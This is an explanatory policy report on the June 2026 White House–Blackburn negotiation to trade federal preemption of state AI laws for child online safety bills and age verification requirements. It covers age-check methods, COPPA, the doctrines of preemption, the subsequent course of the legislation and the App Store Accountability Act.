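# The Federal Age Verification Mandate in the White House's June 2026 AI Preemption Offer

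## What age verification and federal preemption mean

In June 2026 the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, were negotiating a trade. Congress would override some state laws on artificial intelligence, a priority of the technology industry. In return the White House would back the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (a bill against unauthorised AI replicas of people) and "age verification requirements". Blackburn's spokesperson denied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that this amounted to "blanket pre-emption" of state laws on AI or child safety. The negotiators had published no text, so the offer's practical meaning depends on two loosely used terms. An age verification requirement can mean that users must submit a selfie or a passport. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can remove a single clause of a state statute or every state law on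 a subject.

### Ways of checking age

Age verification, in the strict sense, means establishing a user's age from evidence such as an identity document, a bank record or a digital credential. Age estimation means inferring a probable age from a face, a voice or behaviour, without proof of identity. Age assurance covers both, as well as unsupported declarations of age by a user or a parent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that people say "age verification" for the whole range of age-checking methods, and it objects to all of them because each collects sensitive information (EFF 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the 1998 children's privacy law COPPA, also includes estimation and inference under "age verification" in a footnote to its February 2026 *COPPA* enforcement statement. The phrase in the June 2026 offer therefore does not settle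 whether a selfie would be enough.

The simplest check is self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box or types a birthdate. It costs almost nothing and excludes nobody who is entitled to enter, but any child willing to lie can get past it. With parental attestation, an adult enters the child's age when setting up an account or approves what the child wants to do. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that a company can confirm that someone is over 18 and claims to be the parent, but that this does not establish that the person is the parent.

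Identity documents establish age more reliably. The user photographs a driving licence or passport and usually takes a selfie or short video. The company doing the check tests whether the document is genuine and the faces match, and sometimes whether a live person is in front of the camera, then reads the birthdate. But many people have no document to show. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Identifying Minors Online* (2026), about 1.7% of Americans aged 14 and 15 have a driving licence, against roughly 25% of 16-year-olds and 60% of 18-year-olds. At most 54% of citizens have a valid passport. The problem is worst where a law sets the age line at 13 or 16, because minors just above it have to prove their age and few have the documents.

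Existing records can be used to check age in place of identity documents. In a bank check, the user picks her bank from a list, logs in and lets the bank confirm that she is over 18. Mobile networks in Britain can also check age, because they filter adult content by default and so already know which customers have proved they are adults. The user gives her phone number and enters a code sent to it, and the network reports whether she has proved she is an adult. Carriers elsewhere may hold no such record. Credit cards are poor evidence of age in the United States because a parent can add a child to an account, and some banks set no minimum age. Some verification companies search commercial and government databases for signs that an email address or Social Security number belongs to an adult.

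Face estimation software needs only a camera and estimates age from a selfie or video. It cannot reliably separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so the operator has to turn away everyone who is not clearly above the age limit or send them to another method. Behavioural inference estimates age from data a service already holds, such as messages about a birthday or classes, so it cannot work on a first visit. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google began estimating ages by machine learning in the United States in July 2025 and turns off personalised advertising for accounts that its model classifies as belonging to minors.

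The usual digital credential is a driving licence in a phone app. Pornhub admits users in Louisiana through the state's LA Wallet app. The most private designs use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets a phone prove that its user is over 18 without revealing anything else. But most states have no digital ID that websites can use, and a digital driving licence doesn't help a 15-year-old who has no licence.

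| Method | What it takes from the user | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A tick or a birthdate | The service |
| Parental attestation | The child's age, often with proof of the parent's own identity | The service or app store |
| Identity document | Name, birthdate and photograph, usually also a selfie | A verification company, or the service if it runs its own check |
| Bank record | A login at the user's own bank | The bank learns who is asking; the asker learns which bank, and a yes or no |
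| Mobile record | A phone number | The company checking, which passes it to the network |
| Face estimation | A selfie or video | A verification company or the service |
| Inference from behaviour | Activity on the service, sometimes outside data | The service, sometimes a contractor |
| Digital credential | Proof of age from a digital licence | Depends on the design; with a zero-knowledge proof, the service never learns the user's identity |

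### Where the check sits

Every age check involves two jobs: deciding whether the user is old enough, and acting on the answer. A website or app can do both, or hire a verification company for the first. Alternatively, an app store or operating system can determine the user's age once and send apps an age signal, a message that gives the user's age band. Rescorla and colleagues analyse these arrangements in general terms. As an example, suppose the law closes a chatbot to under-18s, and a 15-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man both want to use it.

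The chatbot's website sends both of them to a verification company. He uploads his licence, and the company sends him back with confirmation that he is old enough. She has no licence, and the company judges from her selfie that she is too young, so she can't get in unless she uses a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere without the rule. The verification company now has his name and knows which chatbot he wanted to use, while the chatbot company receives only the confirmation of his age. No technical barrier stops the two companies from pooling what they know, so he has to trust them not to. He may also have to verify his age again at the next site, or at this one if his browser deletes its cookies.

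A check inside the app works similarly. The app can request the phone's location, so a VPN helps the girl less. The man can no longer easily tell who gets his picture, because the app may send it to the verification company or to the chatbot company's own servers.

If app stores check ages, an adult proves his age once, to Apple or Google. Later downloads need no new check, and the chatbot company receives the signal "18 or over" but no documents. The store refuses a minor the download or, if the law lets parents decide, asks a parent. Adults who never wanted a chatbot also have to prove their age if they want an unrestricted store account. A minor who is refused the app can still open the chatbot's website in her phone's browser.

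An age check in the operating system during phone setup can close part of that gap. The system can send the age signal to the browser as well as to apps, and the browser can pass it to websites that are willing to act on it, so the girl is refused on the site as well as in the app. But if an adult sets up a phone and then hands it over, the system treats the next user as an adult too, and on a family computer with a single account, it treats the girl as if she were her father's age. People can also install a desktop browser that ignores the signal. And unless the system asks for her permission first, any website she visits could learn that she is a minor.

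Supporters of age checks in app stores compare them to checks at a shop counter. Representative John James, who sponsors the App Store Accountability Act, wants to hold technology companies to the standard of "local corner stores", as he put it in Biometric Update's *Age verification fight erupts as Congress moves to regulate online spaces*. The comparison suits adults-only apps, but it suits chatbots less well if the law is meant to give minors a gentler version, because a store can refuse a download but cannot change how a chatbot answers. The chatbot company has to act on the age signal, and a store with millions of apps can hardly test whether each developer does. Some large platforms support checks in the store, while companies that run the stores warn of technical and privacy problems.

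### What COPPA already requires

Existing federal law mostly leaves these choices to companies. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a commercial online service to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed to children and to general-audience services with actual knowledge that a user is under 13. COPPA does not cover teenagers. It also does not cover app downloads and purchases, a gap that *Virginia lawmakers consider digital protections for children* (All Virginia News, 2026) mentions in describing a state app store bill.

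COPPA has strict rules for obtaining a parent's consent but loose ones for establishing a child's age. Rijo lists the accepted forms of consent, including a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder, a video call with trained staff, and a government ID that the company matches to a face. Under FTC staff guidance, general-audience services need not ask visitors their age. A service that does ask, without steering the answer, may rely on the reply even if the child lied. Only "mixed audience" services, which are directed to children but do not target them as their main audience, must establish age before collecting more than a few permitted kinds of data. The Congressional Research Service finds no federal statute that explicitly requires websites in general to determine users' ages.

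The actual-knowledge test gives a general-audience company a reason not to check users' ages, because it has no COPPA duties to an 11-year-old's parents until it learns the child's age. A good age check would reveal that age and trigger the full duties. Some newer bills would instead use constructive knowledge, which the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains as what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. Under that test, not knowing a user's age protects a company much less, so a bill can push companies towards age checks without requiring them.

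Until 2026, checking a user's age also carried a legal risk. A child's photograph counts as personal information, so a service that took a selfie from a ten-year-old to estimate her age might break COPPA by doing so. *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes this problem. The FTC's February 2026 statement, which the Commission adopted 2-0, removed much of the risk. The FTC will not act against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine age. To qualify, services must use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly, secure it, describe it in their privacy policy, and share it only with third parties that give written assurances. They must also take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. Services aimed mainly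 at children get no exemption, because they have to treat every user as a child anyway.

The statement permits age checks but doesn't require them. It offers limited protection, because the FTC can withdraw it and states can also sue under COPPA. The FTC promised to review its COPPA rule "in the coming months" to address age checks, but it appears not to have proposed an amendment by early December 2026.

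### Conflict, floor, ceiling and subject matter

A new federal mandate would add to any laws the states have already enacted. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of preemption. Preemption is express when Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law, and implied when courts infer this from the statute's structure and purpose.

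Conflict preemption is comparatively narrow. Courts usually infer it, though Congress can also write it into a bill. It overrides state law where obeying both state and federal law is a "physical impossibility", or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a federal law requires game platforms to limit minors' spending. That law would probably preempt a state law forbidding platforms to limit any user's spending, but a state law giving parents extra controls might well survive. The obstacle test is more flexible than the impossibility test. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, note that the Supreme Court has found an obstacle where state law frustrated an intent to create a uniform national system, so a state law can be preempted even if a company could obey both laws.

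Congress can also set how far states may depart from the federal standard. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may set stricter pollution standards but not weaker ones. Duke University (2022) describes a floor as an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws. A ceiling is a maximum that states may not exceed.

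A hypothetical state law shows how much the choice matters. It requires chatbot companies to cut off users under 18 at 10 p.m. and forbids them to demand any evidence of age beyond a stated birthdate. In this example, Congress then passes a law requiring chatbot companies to verify ages from documents or records and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine.

Conflict preemption would invalidate the second clause, because a company cannot both demand evidence and refrain from demanding it. The curfew would very likely survive, since a company can verify ages, give the reminder and still switch off at ten. A federal floor would have the same results, but the curfew's survival would be more certain because the savings clause expressly protects it as a stricter rule. A federal ceiling would preempt the curfew too, because the state would be requiring more than Congress allowed.

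The June 2026 offer used yet another formula. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes the deal, reports that Blackburn's office described it as "subject-matter" preemption, meaning that states could not legislate on the subjects the package addresses. Unlike a conflict test, which compares what the state and federal laws require, this test considers only what they are about. Whether the curfew survives therefore depends on how the drafters define the subject. If it is age verification, the curfew probably survives. If it is minors' use of chatbots, the curfew falls, even though companies could easily have obeyed both laws. Teenagers in that state would then lose a protection without a replacement, because the federal law has no curfew. A state law on AI in hiring would survive unless the final text also covered hiring.

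## The June 2026 offer and what became of it

By June 2026 the Trump administration had spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress had refused twice. The June offer was a new attempt to win enough votes. It brought in the senator who had done most to defeat the first attempt, in exchange for a set of bills that she and many child safety groups already wanted. Six months later, the negotiators appear to have published no text, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the package.

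### Earlier attempts

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget reconciliation bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate and so could pass without Democratic votes. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* describes how Blackburn negotiated a shorter and narrower version, then withdrew her support on the Senate floor a day later. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Governors, lawmakers from both parties, consumer advocates and child safety groups had warned that it would wipe out state protections before Congress enacted any replacement, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. The June 2026 offer at least partly met that objection by pairing preemption with new federal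 rules.

The second attempt used the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort in November 2025. They hoped to head off new regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Within days the White House had revived a plan for an executive order that it had floated in November, as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported.

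Trump wrote that there "must be only One Rulebook" for AI, MeriTalk reported, and on 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. It also denied some funding from a federal broadband programme to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

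The order had achieved little by the time of the offer. In a Washington Legal Foundation commentary on 22 June 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wrote that only the Justice Department had met the order's March deadline. The Commerce Department had not published its evaluation of onerous state laws, and this delayed the Federal Communications Commission, which was supposed to act on it. The FTC had not issued its promised statement on preemption, but on 1 July it voted 2-0 to seek comment on a draft.

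The task force had one success, in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI Act in April 2026, the Justice Department intervened on its side, and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. In May Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits. Jung concluded that litigation can remove only one law at a time and that broad preemption has to come from Congress.

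The administration had already gone back to Congress by then. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework, which it wanted Congress to enact by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under it, states would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centres and control of their purchasing. But they would not be able to regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people do with their products, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*.

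Under the framework's exception for children, Congress should not stop states "from enforcing their own generally applicable laws protecting children", as quoted in IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*. Which state laws this protects depends on the phrase "generally applicable". The exception clearly covers a law against the sexual exploitation of children, which applies whether or not the offender uses AI. It may not cover a law written only for chatbots, because such a law does not apply generally. Biometric Update paraphrases the exception more broadly, as letting states keep their traditional police powers to protect children.

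The same week, Blackburn released her own 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would preempt only state laws that conflict with it and would put a duty of care on AI developers. The White House wanted wider preemption and had warned Congress against "open-ended liability". It had also asked for age assurance on AI platforms, but not age verification. The two sides therefore began negotiating with different positions on preemption, liability and age checks.

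### The talks of June 2026

Axios broke the story on 8 June 2026. Its best evidence was an on-the-record statement from Blackburn's office that she was leading talks with the White House to "finalize legislative text" for the package. The office specified the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which has a duty of care that the House version lacks, but named no bill for the "age verification requirements". The word "finalize" suggests some draft existed.

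That same Monday, White House officials met with child safety groups and with technology companies. The Washington Post was the first to report the meeting with the groups. Politico then described both sets of meetings in an article reproduced in full on a blog as politicalnewsz1's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026).

Two of the officials were Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council. The offices of Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and of the first lady, Melania Trump, sent representatives. Across the table were four advocacy groups:

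- the American Principles Project, a conservative group
- the Ethics and Public Policy Center, also conservative
- the National Center on Sexual Exploitation
- the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), which is nonpartisan

Apple, Meta, Google and xAI sent people to the industry meetings, according to one of Politico's anonymous sources. No civil liberties group that opposes age checks appears on either list.

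The officials asked the advocates whether they would support a package containing Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and Senator Mike Lee's App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores and developers verify users' ages. Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser at the American Principles Project who was in the room, told Politico that officials presented the two bills as a baseline for negotiation and "the core that the White House wanted to promote". These meetings are the main reason to think that "age verification requirements" meant the App Store Accountability Act.

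It was the advocates who asked for the GUARD Act, which would regulate AI chatbots to protect minors, or for some other regulation of children's use of chatbots. Some said their support depended on it. The offer as first described may therefore have contained no age check for chatbots. Schweppe thought the officials were receptive to the request, but nobody has shown that the White House agreed to add an age check.

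The officials also asked about overriding state laws on children's online safety, separately from state AI laws. Politico reported that the White House had not decided whether to override a wide range of state AI rules or only those on narrow subjects such as verifying the ages of social media users. Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, said the plan would keep "states from legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package". Schweppe said the advocates came away feeling that the proposal would override most state child safety rules for technology.

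Both accounts can be true, because a package that addressed most issues in children's online safety could displace most state law on those issues and still fit Cook's description.

It is less clear what the White House itself had offered. An official who spoke anonymously to Politico called the meetings "pre-decisional", said "Nothing was agreed to", and added that the White House "does not have a position on the proposals discussed". But Biometric Update wrote that the offices at the meeting had reportedly expressed support for the two bills. The public record consists of one senator's description of a negotiation, the recollections of people the White House consulted, and an official's denial that anything had been decided. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026), a James Madison Institute commentary dated 17 June, noted that the public still did not know how broad the preemption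 would be.

### A three-year term from another bill

Axios reported that a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state AI laws for three years, but some reports attribute that term to the White House package. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* does so in its subtitle and again at the end, where it asks whether senators will accept "a three-year freeze on state AI laws". It cites Axios for the story, but Axios mentioned the House draft only to say that it was no longer the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. The Next Web also attributed two other features of the House draft to the package: a formal legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, and a duty on some developers to address risks before they release a model. It also dated the 99-1 vote to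 2026 instead of 2025.

Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June, four days before the Axios report. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use or deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk, and penalties could reach $1 million a day. Trahan's office listed some of the state laws the draft would displace, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft does not distinguish from preemption.

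| | Obernolte–Trahan draft | June 2026 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Who was behind it | Six House members from both parties | Blackburn and the White House |
| Text | Public since 4 June 2026 | None published |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | Those on the "same subject matter" as the package |
| How long | Three years | No term reported by Axios or Politico |
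| Federal rules in return | Safety duties for large AI developers | Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES Act, age verification |

The mistake changes the bargain considerably, because after three years states could again pass the laws they had wanted unless Congress acted to prevent it, whereas preemption without an end date lasts until Congress repeals it. The package could include a time limit, but nobody has documented one.

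The House draft was also badly received. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state AI law into a federal ceiling. His group had already been running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Jung recounts for WLF. Support was qualified even among AI companies. Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

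### Arguments over the trade

Schweppe argued for the trade largely in terms of votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans needed Democrats. Preemption had failed on its own, but child safety bills had support in both parties, and the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024. He said the White House understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption". His own group would support the trade only if federal law replaced any state child safety rules it displaced with strong rules on the same topics, a condition he said the other advocates shared.

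The condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds because it covers only the state laws that exist when the deal is made. One conservative advocate, speaking anonymously to Politico, accepted preemption as a normal part of the constitutional order but feared a deal that would "block some future action that we need on the state level". This objection applies especially to subject-matter preemption, because a state could not respond if a new kind of product within the package's subject harmed children two years later. Josh Golin, who directs the child advocacy group Fairplay, wanted Congress to pass the strongest possible Kids Online Safety Act but said that states should be able to keep passing and enforcing their own laws, CT Mirror reported.

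Some of the sharpest criticism came from organisations that want preemption. Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, told Biometric Update that combining the issues "could sabotage the ongoing debate surrounding each of these issues". She wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws in a separate bill and keep working on the child safety and replica bills, because she considered them all flawed.

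Loesel went further and argued that the administration should abandon the deal even if it could pass, because it would trade free expression online for free markets. He argued that the Kids Online Safety Act would push platforms to suppress lawful speech, the NO FAKES Act would encourage them to delete content before investigating, and age verification would make adults prove their identity to reach lawful content. In return, the administration would get what he called "a narrow, still undefined preemption of state AI laws". The Next Web reported that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, also warned that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it".

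If Cook described the preemption accurately, Loesel had good reason to complain that it was narrow. A package about children, digital replicas and age checks would not touch state laws on frontier model safety or automated hiring decisions, the kinds of law that the industry and the White House had been trying to stop since 2025. The administration would have endorsed a duty of care for online platforms and in return preempted mainly state laws that resembled it. To preempt more, it would have had to widen the package's subject or drop the subject-matter test, and either change would have lost it the support of child safety groups. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported on 24 June that factions inside the White House were divided over how broadly the deal should preempt state AI laws, but did not identify who belonged to which faction.

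The companies had mixed interests too. All four that met White House officials had shown interest in a single set of federal rules. But Apple and Google oppose the App Store Accountability Act, which would require their app stores to check ages, while Meta has lobbied for it in Congress and the states. A technology lobbyist told Politico that the package came as a surprise, given the industry's concerns about the bills and their "likely lack of support in the House".

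Trahan doubted that the talks could produce a bipartisan bill. Everything she had heard about Blackburn's role sounded partisan, she said, and "I just don't think that has a chance of passing". She had a competing proposal to defend, but her doubt was reasonable, since a package that only Republicans liked could not reach 60 votes. Jung's commentary does not discuss Blackburn's June talks, but he also thought any preemption would need bipartisan compromise, and that compromise alone would not be enough. His evidence was the House draft, which met with hostility even though it had sponsors from both parties and made large concessions to the states.

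Senate leaders of both parties were open to an AI bill in principle, but neither did much to advance the plan. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, warned that many senators worried about states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saw little room for it in the calendar. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer would rather wait until after the November elections, when Democrats expected to have more bargaining power.

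### From the summer to December

The offer ran into trouble within about two weeks. Besides the division in the White House, Axios found the two chambers far apart on important provisions and child safety groups uneasy about preempting state laws. Blackburn was still optimistic and said she was grateful that the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care". Her statement is the evidence for that support, which would be a big change from the White House's March warning about liability and its statement earlier in June that it had no position.

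The House then made the trade harder to complete. In the same week, leaders of its Energy and Commerce Committee unveiled a compromise, the KIDS Act, whose version of the Kids Online Safety Act left out the duty of care. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who sponsors the Senate bill with Blackburn, called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 to 117. The White House was still trying to win congressional support for preempting some state AI laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

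Blackburn and Blumenthal dismissed the House bill as "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement from Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). But Trahan, who had given Blackburn's package no chance, urged fellow Democrats to vote for the House bill. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called it "a good first step" and said its preemption set a floor rather than a ceiling, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. Democrats had shown that they would vote for a child safety package with some preemption, but not that they would accept the wider preemption of AI laws. House leaders had also just dropped the provision that Blackburn most wanted.

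In the Senate, the child safety bills went ahead on their own. On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote. Blackburn told the committee that the bill had 75 co-sponsors and called the House version "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The committee also approved bills on parental controls for chatbots, chatbot privacy for minors and AI toys. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists four child safety measures, and neither the NO FAKES Act nor the App Store Accountability Act is among them.

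The SCREEN Act, another of Lee's bills, was the only bill on the agenda whose main purpose was age verification. It would require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. Senators favoured it by 15 to 13, but it did not advance because the committee lacked a quorum. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports the failure but later says that the committee advanced the bill. The committee's own list leaves it out.

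Cruz said he would next seek passage on the Senate floor and continue negotiating with the House. By 26 August the Senate had scheduled no vote, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026). Blackburn and Blumenthal were demanding that Congress pass the bill before the end of the year. Meta agreed on 26 August to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories that its platforms had harmed young users. If a federal court approves the settlement, Meta will have to adopt an age assurance system and have outsiders test it every year. According to The Record, the Kids Online Safety Act was unlikely to pass before the November elections but could pass in the lame-duck session between the elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

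By September, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were drafting a separate Senate bill to override state AI laws. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters and notes that the senators had published no text. Blackburn was not one of the three. The federal protection offered in exchange for preemption was now against biological and nuclear threats, and the reported terms include nothing about children or age checks. Cruz was also handling child safety separately from AI, having cancelled an AI markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

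On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot displace state law. It gave the White House a way to respond to public alarm about AI without a statute while binding safeguards were stalled in Congress. States kept legislating on the subjects of the June talks. On 10 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 child online safety bills, one of them on companion chatbots.

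The defence bill remained a possible legislative vehicle in the lame-duck session. In June the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, had filed amendments to it on explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The amendments included neither age verification nor AI preemption, and they competed with Blackburn's package for the same few weeks of Senate time. There is no sign that the June package entered the defence bill.

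At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the main attempts of the past year to override state AI laws had still produced no statute. Unless Congress acts before the session ends in early January 2027, the Kids Online Safety Act, the App Store Accountability Act and the other bills in the talks will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will hold both chambers then, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the White House would need their leaders' consent even to bring a package to a vote.

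The leading preemption bill has also moved away from the terms of the June offer. The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's successor to their earlier draft, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state protections for minors. In a summary of 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand.

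## The App Store Accountability Act

The June 2026 offer did not specify its "age verification requirements". Senator Mike Lee's App Store Accountability Act is the best guide to them, because White House officials raised it by name with child safety groups on 8 June, according to the Politico article that politicalnewsz1 reposted. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the officials presented five points at that meeting: one on the Kids Online Safety Act, two on preemption, and two on app stores and app developers. Two of Mitchell's sources said the package would include Lee's bill. Advocates were meanwhile pressing to add the SCREEN Act and the GUARD Act, so the offer's phrase probably did not refer to age checks on pornography sites or chatbots.

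This is still an inference, because Mitchell's sources were anonymous, the White House denied having a position, and the James Madison Institute called the bill's inclusion only "rumored". The negotiators could also have kept the idea and changed the terms, as the House has done.

The Act has a Senate version and a House version. Lee introduced the Senate bill, S. 1586, in May 2025. The bill follows a Utah law of the same name, according to Deseret News (2025). By August 2026 it had not advanced beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to My Democracy's *Should App Stores Verify Users' Ages and Get Parental Consent for Minors?* In March 2026, Representative John James offered a complete replacement for his House bill, H.R. 3149. The House Energy and Commerce Committee then voted 26 to 23 to send the amended bill to the full House, according to its *Full Committee Markup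 Recap*. The terms below come from the U.S. Senate's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), which is Lee's text, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026), which is James's replacement.

### Which stores must check ages, and how

Lee's bill covers any company that owns or controls an app store with more than five million users in the United States. James's substitute drops the user threshold and covers companies that own, control or license both a store and the operating system it runs on. Apple's App Store and Google Play meet both tests. An independent Android store with six million U.S. users would meet the first but probably not the second. Both versions apply only to stores that distribute apps for phones and tablets, which excludes stores that serve only laptops, games consoles or televisions.

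A covered store must ask for the age of anyone who opens an account, then verify the person's age band with a "commercially available method or process that is reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". A typed birthdate alone would not be enough, because asking and verifying are separate duties. But neither version lists acceptable methods or sets a permitted error rate, and the House substitute specifies that its store duties do not require anyone to submit government identification. A store could therefore meet the verification duty with face estimation for most people, but it would need a more accurate method for those near 18. Under the House substitute, a user may contest the result, and the store has five days to respond.

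The two versions differ on people who already have accounts. Lee's bill requires the check only when someone opens an account, but it also requires stores to let developers determine the age band of "any user", which a store can hardly do without checking its existing customers. The House substitute gives stores 18 months from enactment to verify accounts that existed on the date of enactment. It seems to leave a gap, though, because the duty to check new accounts also starts 18 months after enactment. On a literal reading, nobody has to check accounts opened during those 18 months.

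Each version has four age bands. Lee's version uses under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The House substitute groups 13- to 16-year-olds together and puts 17-year-olds in a separate band.

### What parents approve

When the check shows that a user is a minor, the store must link the account to a parent's account and then obtain the parent's consent before the minor downloads or buys an app or makes an in-app purchase. The parent first sees a disclosure of what personal information the app collects, what it shares with third parties and how the developer protects it. The disclosure also includes any age rating and content description the app has, but neither version requires anyone to rate apps. The House substitute also requires a single dashboard where parents can grant and withdraw consent.

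The store has to verify that the person acting as the parent is an adult, but not that she is the child's parent, so an 18-year-old friend could approve a 14-year-old's downloads. The House substitute explicitly allows a verified adult to attest to the child's age band and to being the parent, and the child then need not submit a selfie or a document. This avoids the problem that few young teenagers have identity documents, but it lets a parent who wants fewer restrictions overstate the child's age.

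Consent expires when the developer makes a "significant change" to the app. The term comes from Utah's act, and later state bills adopted it, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026). In both federal versions, the term means a material change to the terms of service or privacy policy that has one of several listed effects, such as altering the age rating or sharing new kinds of data. Lee's list includes new advertisements or in-app purchases and any change to the app's functions that a reasonable person would consider material. The House substitute leaves out changes to functions and counts new ways of making money only if they materially expand the use of personal information.

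That omission matters for AI products, whose behaviour can change a great deal without new kinds of data collection. Suppose a company gives its homework assistant a flirtatious voice persona and amends its terms to cover it. Lee's version would probably require the store to ask parents for consent again. The House substitute would require this only if the change also altered the age rating or content description, or met one of the tests about data. If the company changed the assistant without materially amending its terms or privacy policy, neither version would require new consent.

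### What developers must do with the age signal

The app store sends the developer a signal showing the user's age band and, for a minor, whether a parent has consented. The store does not have to disclose anything else about the user. Developers must request this information when someone downloads the app, when they make a significant change to it, and when they need the information to comply with another law. They must use the signal to determine the user's age. The House substitute lets a developer rely on its own assessment instead if it has "clear and convincing evidence" that its assessment is more accurate.

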